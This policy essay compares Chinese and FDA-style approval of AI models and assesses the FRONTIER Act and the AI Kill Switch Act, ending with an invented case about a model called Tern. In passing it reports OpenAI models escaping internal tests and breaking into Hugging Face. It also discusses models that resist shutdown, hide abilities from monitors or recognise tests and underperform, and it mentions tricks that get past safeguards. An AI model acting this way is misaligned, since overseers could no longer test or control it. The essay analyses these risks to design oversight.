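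The standard is officially a recommendation. Tech Jack Solutions, which sells compliance services, points out that recommended standards become binding in practice once the regulator relies on them, and according to its text, this one supports the filing process. The standard's drafters include research institutes linked to the government and the police, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Those companies know the technology, but they also helped write the standard that their smaller rivals have to meet.

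### Unpublished tests and informal demands

Meeting the thresholds doesn't guarantee approval, because officials also test the models with questions they don't publish. In 2024 an employee of a company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that officials had come to its office to test its model. The model failed the first time for unclear reasons, so the company asked its competitors for advice, adjusted the model and passed the second time, in a process that took months. This single anonymous account predates the present standard, and the published thresholds may have reduced the guesswork since then.

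Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that registration began as a light requirement that applied after launch and became licensing because regulators withheld approval until a model satisfied them politically. Loesel writes to warn against government review of models in the United States and gives little evidence for how the change happened. But the Hangzhou account fits the argument, since a regulator doesn't need an explicit power to refuse if companies can't safely launch without a filing number.

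The public list includes approvals but not refusals, abandoned applications or waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how often companies fail or whether officials treat some more leniently than others. Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, but no chatbot developer is known to have challenged a refusal in court, and a developer that expects to need the regulator's approval again has good reason not to sue.

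*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that China's standards body has become less transparent and often delays publishing its standards. The body issued the 2025 standard in April and put it online more than two months later, but still four months before it took effect.

Both countries publish their criteria, but only the FDA regularly publishes reasons and has to defend refusals in court. As the steel exclusions also showed, an agency can publish criteria without explaining its decisions. The FDA often publishes its reasons late and gives little detail for most 510(k) devices. Still, a rejected American applicant is entitled to an explanation, while the Hangzhou company had to ask its competitors for one.

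### How far either system fits frontier models

FDA reviewers start from a company's stated purpose for its product and use it to decide which patients, images and errors to examine. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its developer may not know everything it can do. The agency has already run into this problem with generative AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 accepting that reviewers may be unable to test a representative sample of such a product's possible inputs and outputs.

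The paper suggests assessing such products a little like doctors. A company would run standard tests of medical knowledge and safe behaviour, then check the product in conditions closer to real use, for example by running it in the background without affecting patients. The FDA would test the finished medical product rather than the general-purpose model underneath, and would expect more evidence for products that act independently or could do severe harm. Developers of the underlying models could send the FDA confidential files about them, so a device maker wouldn't need to see another company's secrets.

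In *Regulating a Moving Target*, an analysis for the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) notes that the paper doesn't explain how companies should derive their pass marks, which arguably ought to come first. The paper also raises the question of whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could make sense for software that drafts X-ray reports, because doctors can catch errors and the company can withdraw it. It would be a bad approach for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, since the first sign of trouble might be an outbreak.

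The FDA has not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, and many companies avoid products that would need review. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," a lawyer told MedTech Dive. In a pilot programme, the agency is letting some companies try such tools without prior authorisation, including one that provides therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Many people ask general-purpose chatbots for help with their mental health, but these remain outside the agency's review because it depends on a product's declared purpose. Developers can easily avoid review by not declaring a medical purpose.

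China's system does cover general-purpose chatbots, but its thresholds are based on how often a model gives a bad answer. That works for offensive remarks, where ten in a thousand are roughly ten times as bad as one, but not for a dangerous ability, because an attacker needs only one useful answer and can keep asking. If a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries.

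A stricter pass mark would help less than one might expect. A model that made no mistakes in 1,000 tests could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million attempts. The 31 risks also don't include skill at hacking or designing pathogens. Officials could object to answers that show such skill under the broad heading of national security, but the standard includes no method for testing whether a model has it. Developers may also train their models to pass known tests, whatever the tests measure.

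The De Novo route seems the most useful part of either system for dangers that are hard to specify in advance. The FDA can wait for the first device of a new kind, judge it on its evidence, then publish the risks it found and the controls it required so that later applicants can plan for them. An agency could do the same when a frontier model shows a new dangerous ability. But the method depends on later products resembling the first, and after a year of progress, a new AI model may be much more capable than the one the agency studied.

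### The two systems on the four yardsticks

Applicants can predict the FDA's decisions quite well if a similar device is already on sale, because they can read its special controls and public summary. They can also ask the agency for advice before they apply. Decision dates are harder to predict because reviewers often pause the review clock to ask for more evidence. Makers of generative AI also have no comparable product to look up. In China, developers know the numerical targets but not which questions officials will ask the chatbot, how they will judge its political answers, or how long they will take.

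The FDA is open to pressure through its fees, its meetings with industry and members of Congress. Its refusal of the radiology petition suggests that a written record helps it resist, although one refusal doesn't show how it treats less public requests. In China, the largest developers help write the standard, but officials keep wide discretion. They can withhold a filing number without giving reasons and can ask for a great deal in return for one, so companies probably depend on officials more than officials depend on companies.

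The FDA protects business secrets by keeping source code and training data confidential, but it publishes at least some test results. The Chinese regulator publishes much less about individual products. Neither system is much of a guide to protecting dangerous knowledge, because a spy would gain little from knowing the weaknesses of software that reads mammograms but a lot from a working method for making a model write cyberattacks.

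The FDA's safety record is mixed. Its reviewers found problems with performance tests in every radiology application they examined for the petition, and companies had to address those problems before clearance. But few studies show that the devices improve patients' health, and popular chatbots give medical advice without any review. China's system is meant largely to keep politically unwelcome content from the public, and developers have a strong reason to comply because regulators can take their services offline. CSET doubts that developers will follow the detailed standard closely while they are racing to release new models.

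## Proposals for a review set out in law

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would replace orders like the one against Anthropic with an emergency power defined by Congress. Members of both parties introduced them on 23 July 2026. Under either bill, developers could still release a model without waiting for permission, unlike companies that need FDA approval.

Earlier bills were stricter. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a now-defunct bill that would have created a federal office to evaluate models and banned the deployment of risky ones. A Senate bill from September 2025 would put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme and fine violators at least $1 million a day, but Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress since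 the bill was referred to committee.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the main sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They promise developers "clear rules of the road" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

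Most of the bill concerns disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor. The largest would need a government-licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were good enough.

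The Secretary of Commerce would have the emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to do so by helping someone develop or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

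The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The order would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the restriction. It would expire within 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The government would bear the burden of proof. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written factual basis. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

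Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would not have met several of these requirements, since it gave no supporting facts and no conditions for lifting the order. The bill also lets the Secretary limit an order to certain users or uses, so Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 online while it repaired the safeguard.

The protections are much weaker for short orders. The bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Courts could not review a provisional order while it was the only order in force, except on a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. A claim that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish a critic might not qualify. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end under this bill without a judge seeing it, and the public would see only the document that lifted it.

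Officials could also avoid some of the safeguards. The Secretary must apply the department's published test methods before making a finding, but only if the department has published any, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason to publish none. The bill makes its procedure the only lawful way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who cited a different danger could still use export controls. Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a court would have to decide whether that was a different danger.

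The central factual dispute over Fable 5 would also remain difficult. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same things. The bill's definition covers help with weapons that "is not publicly available", which seems to support that argument, but it excludes publicly accessible information only if people can find it outside general-purpose AI models. Officials could therefore argue that an American model is dangerous for revealing something that a free Chinese model also reveals.

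### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers of the most expensive models to keep a working way to slow those models down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to do so only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the bill.

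| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None |
| Reasons | Written, and public with redactions for final orders | A report to Congress |
| Challenge within the department | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days. Silence counts as refusal |
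| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
| Largest civil fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Representative Ted Lieu, says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. It presents the bill as a response to that episode and to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models.

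The bill may not cover either case. A covered incident must involve a model that resists shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues goals nobody intended, or unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Amazon had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but no such incident was known. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's models escaped during internal tests, so lawyers could argue over whether the escape ended the test.

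Requiring an incident makes the power harder to abuse, because officials have to point to something that happened. It also means waiting for harm, which may be tolerable for a model that starts ignoring instructions in small ways, but not for one that could help someone start an epidemic.

A developer could get to court sooner under Lieu's bill. However, the Secretary would not have to give the developer written reasons, and an order with no expiry date could last indefinitely if nobody in the department reconsidered it.

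### Guardrails from outside Congress

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also wants the executive branch to have a temporary power to restrict models. It would add mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These guardrails would apply whichever law officials used, which would close the export-control loophole in the FRONTIER Act. As an example of possible abuse, the think tank imagines an administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats. Neither House bill sets rules for choosing trusted partners.

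A congressional override would be of limited use. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto. Overturning an order that the President supported would therefore take a two-thirds vote in both houses. With a fixed expiry date, the order would instead end unless the government justified extending it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) appeared on 26 June, the day OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6. It complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. If that was right, Congress could not simply tell officials to publish their standard, because they would have to work one out first.

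The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty about a June draft of federal AI legislation, warning that it relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to build. This is a strong objection to a general licensing system but a weaker one to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, where the Secretary only has to say what would make one model acceptable again. Those conditions could become the first draft of a general rule, much as a De Novo decision does for medical devices.

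### Constitutional limits

Mark and Scher think a system for approving AI models would need new legislation. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Either bill would give officials a firmer basis than a letter that stretches the meaning of "export".

Free speech is a harder problem. In the 1990s the State Department's export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. The case never reached the Supreme Court and isn't binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the code engineers write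 to train a model, because people read and discuss it, but not the model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They expect courts to treat text that people create with a model as the users' own protected speech.

If courts accept that view, the FRONTIER Act's ban on early review could be its weakest clause, because a licensing system for speech must give applicants prompt access to a court. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a judge hear urgent challenges to provisional orders. The government would have much more trouble stopping a research paper, since Mark and Scher say it would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

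### Opposition to any gate

Some critics oppose any approval requirement, even a well-drafted one. They argue that review would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Technology leaders raised the same objection to Trump's first draft order. A statute would also outlast the officials who asked for it, and a later administration could use the power more aggressively.

Loesel, writing about China, warns that light registration can turn into licensing. Under the FRONTIER Act's registration requirement, a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The bill gives officials no express power to reject a complete statement, so a court could stop them from using the requirement to withhold permission, although a developer might prefer to comply quietly rather than sue.

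The June order is the best reply to these critics, because officials shut down two models without any statute written for the purpose. Congress could forbid such orders, but then the government would have no clear power to stop a model that was about to cause a disaster. If Congress does nothing, officials will keep whatever powers they can find in older laws. Even the FRONTIER Act would do little about informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, because a court can't easily undo something a company agreed to do.

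Three state laws offer a lighter alternative, since none requires a developer to get approval before a release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act would override these three laws and replace them with similar federal duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the framework requirements in the earlier draft closely tracked the state laws. The bill would leave a gap, however, because it sets no delay for the ban on state rules but gives developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one able to take clients. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary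 on the bill, points out that nothing ties the ban to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the ban could survive and leave developers under neither set of rules.

### Giving reasons without revealing secrets

A reasoned decision about a dangerous model may involve a working method of attack, the government's test questions, an intelligence source and the developer's trade secrets. These need to be kept from different people. The developer, for instance, has to know the method of attack to block it, and Anthropic complained in June that it had received only verbal evidence.

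One option is to put the secrets in a classified annex and publish the rest. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days, in unclassified form as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. But officials could put embarrassing material in the annex along with dangerous material, and keep it closed for years. Congress's inquiry into the September 11 attacks finished in December 2002, but the public could not read 28 pages on possible foreign support for the hijackers until July 2016.

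An unclassified summary lets the affected company respond to the government's case, as the Ralls ruling requires when the government takes property on security grounds. American criminal courts have used summaries since 1980 under the Classified Information Procedures Act. A judge can accept a summary in place of the secret evidence if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence as the evidence would. If the judge rejects the summary, prosecutors may have to reveal more or drop part of the case.

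Having to choose between disclosing evidence and dropping an order puts pressure on the government. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts, had to be told enough about the allegations to answer them. The government dropped some of the orders instead of disclosing more. Dropping an order against a dangerous AI model could be much worse, so a law should let officials rely on test results they can share and use intelligence only when other evidence is not enough.

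Security-cleared lawyers can challenge evidence that their clients are not allowed to see. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that Guantánamo prisoners could challenge their detention, cleared lawyers read the classified files at a secure office near Washington. Prisoners won more than half of the cases decided over the next two years, although later appeal rulings made winning much harder. The lawyers could not discuss the secret evidence with their clients, who were often the only people able to explain it.

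AI developers are in a better position than prisoners because some of their engineers can get clearances. But vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, which is too long for a start-up facing a 45-day order. The government could keep a standing panel of cleared lawyers and independent testers for such companies.

At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, with no exception for classified material. Officials might then leave their best evidence out of an order, or fight in court over whether the bill requires them to disclose it to people without clearances.

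Judges can also read the evidence in private, but this works only if they do read it. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash without any judge seeing it. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment on board. A federal appeals court nevertheless rejected the families' claim that the Air Force had committed fraud.

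Judges who hear only one side can miss errors in what they read. The court that approves intelligence surveillance allowed the FBI to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and renewed its permission three times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The judges had no opposing lawyer to point these out, while the inspector general could compare the applications with the FBI's files. Inspectors general usually report long after a decision, so they are better at finding a pattern of abuse than at helping a particular company.

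Some secrets lose their value quickly, and officials can publish those after a delay. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Companies meet the deadline in more than nine cases out of ten. The same approach would suit a trick for getting past an AI model's safeguards, provided the developer can block it, but not instructions for making a pathogen, which stay dangerous.

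### Published tests and gaming

Volkswagen cheated on the official emissions test by selling diesel cars with software that could recognise when they were being tested, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the law allowed. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during normal driving. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add further tests and would not say what they were, though the emission limits stayed public.

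An AI agency could publish its threshold but keep the test tasks secret. It could also publish a set of practice tasks and compare a model's results on the two sets. Suppose a model completes 12 of 100 practice hacking tasks but 38 of 100 secret ones of similar difficulty. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The developer may have trained the model to fail or refuse the practice tasks, since developers want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities.

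If officials send the tasks to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. To keep the tasks secret, the agency would have to run the model in a secure facility or replace the tasks after each use. It could publish retired tasks so that outsiders could judge whether they were fair.

A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, even if its developer is honest. The Kill Switch Act treats hiding an ability from monitoring as a covered incident, except during structured testing, where evaluators would be most likely to catch it. Testers can partly compensate by making tasks resemble ordinary work and by checking the model's behaviour after release, but no test, published or secret, can guarantee that a model has shown its full ability.

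### An invented case

The following hypothetical case uses the FRONTIER Act's time limits and adds a log of outside contacts, a three-layer decision and a rule for comparing models.

A company called Alder has released a model named Tern. Under the published rule, officials test a new model and the best model already open to the public on the same 100 secret hacking tasks. They may restrict the new model if it completes at least 15 more tasks than the public one.

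At noon on day 0, a security firm shows officials a trick that gets past Tern's safeguards. The officials run the test with the trick, and Tern completes 41 tasks against 17 for the other model, a margin of 24. At 6 p.m. the Secretary signs a hold that limits Tern to vetted users. The hold states the margin and the rule, and expires on day 45. Alder's cleared engineers receive the trick that night.

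Alder replies on day 6. It submits a new filter, asks for a hearing and complains that officials gave Tern ten attempts at each task but the other model only one. The complaint is correct. With ten attempts each, the other model completes 24 tasks, which cuts Tern's margin to 17, still above the threshold. With the filter on, Tern completes 26, a margin of only 2. On day 20, after the hearing, the Secretary lets the public use the filtered version and issues a final order that restricts the unfiltered version to vetted users.

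| Layer of the decision | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The rule, the scores, the error over attempts, the remaining restriction and what would end it |
| Confidential | Alder, the court and the inspector general | How the filter works and which customers lost access |
| Classified | The judge, Alder's cleared lawyers and congressional committees | The trick, the 100 tasks and intelligence about likely attackers |

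Unlike a published security clearance decision, the public layer names the applicant, because everyone would recognise Alder anyway.

According to the contact log, Alder's chief executive phoned the Secretary on day 3, and an investor in a rival company wrote to officials on day 5 urging a permanent ban. The log doesn't show whether either message had any effect. But an auditor can check whether the draft decision changed afterwards, which the inspector general couldn't do for the unrecorded meetings about steel.

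Alder appeals on day 22 because it wants to sell the unfiltered version as well. The judge reads the classified layer in private and hears Alder's security-cleared lawyer. Both sides now accept the corrected scores, so the only question is whether the Secretary may restrict a version with a margin of 17 when a safer version is available. On day 50 the judge upholds the order, which expires on day 110 unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

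A discretionary order would have been faster to impose and to lift. Officials could have shut Tern down at noon without testing it, and lifted the order on day 6 after a quick look at the filter. If each hour of open access carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that costs $1 billion, the six hours spent on testing and paperwork have an expected cost of $600,000. If the law had required the full hearing before any hold, the expected cost of 20 days of open access would have been $48 million. The hold therefore has to come before the full hearing and the full reasons. Officials who believe an attack is already under way should be able to sign a hold before they finish the test.

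Users lose more from the 14 extra days at the end than from the six hours at the start. If public access to Tern is worth $3 million a day to Alder and its customers, they lose $42 million, and a hospital that wanted to use it to find flaws in its own network waits another two weeks. Congress could let the Secretary lift a hold immediately and write the reasons within a few days. That would also make it easier for a chief executive with direct access to the Secretary to get a hold lifted, so the retest should still come first.

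The expiry date creates a risk that an open-ended order avoids. If officials miss their deadline, Tern becomes available to the public again whether or not it is safe, and the FRONTIER Act forbids a second provisional order on the same facts. A hold signed just before the 43-day government shutdown of autumn 2025 would have expired two days after officials came back to work, leaving only those two days for testing unless the department had kept its testers on duty. Congress could pause the countdown during a shutdown, but a budget dispute could then keep a harmless model off the market, just as one delayed foreign investors at CFIUS.
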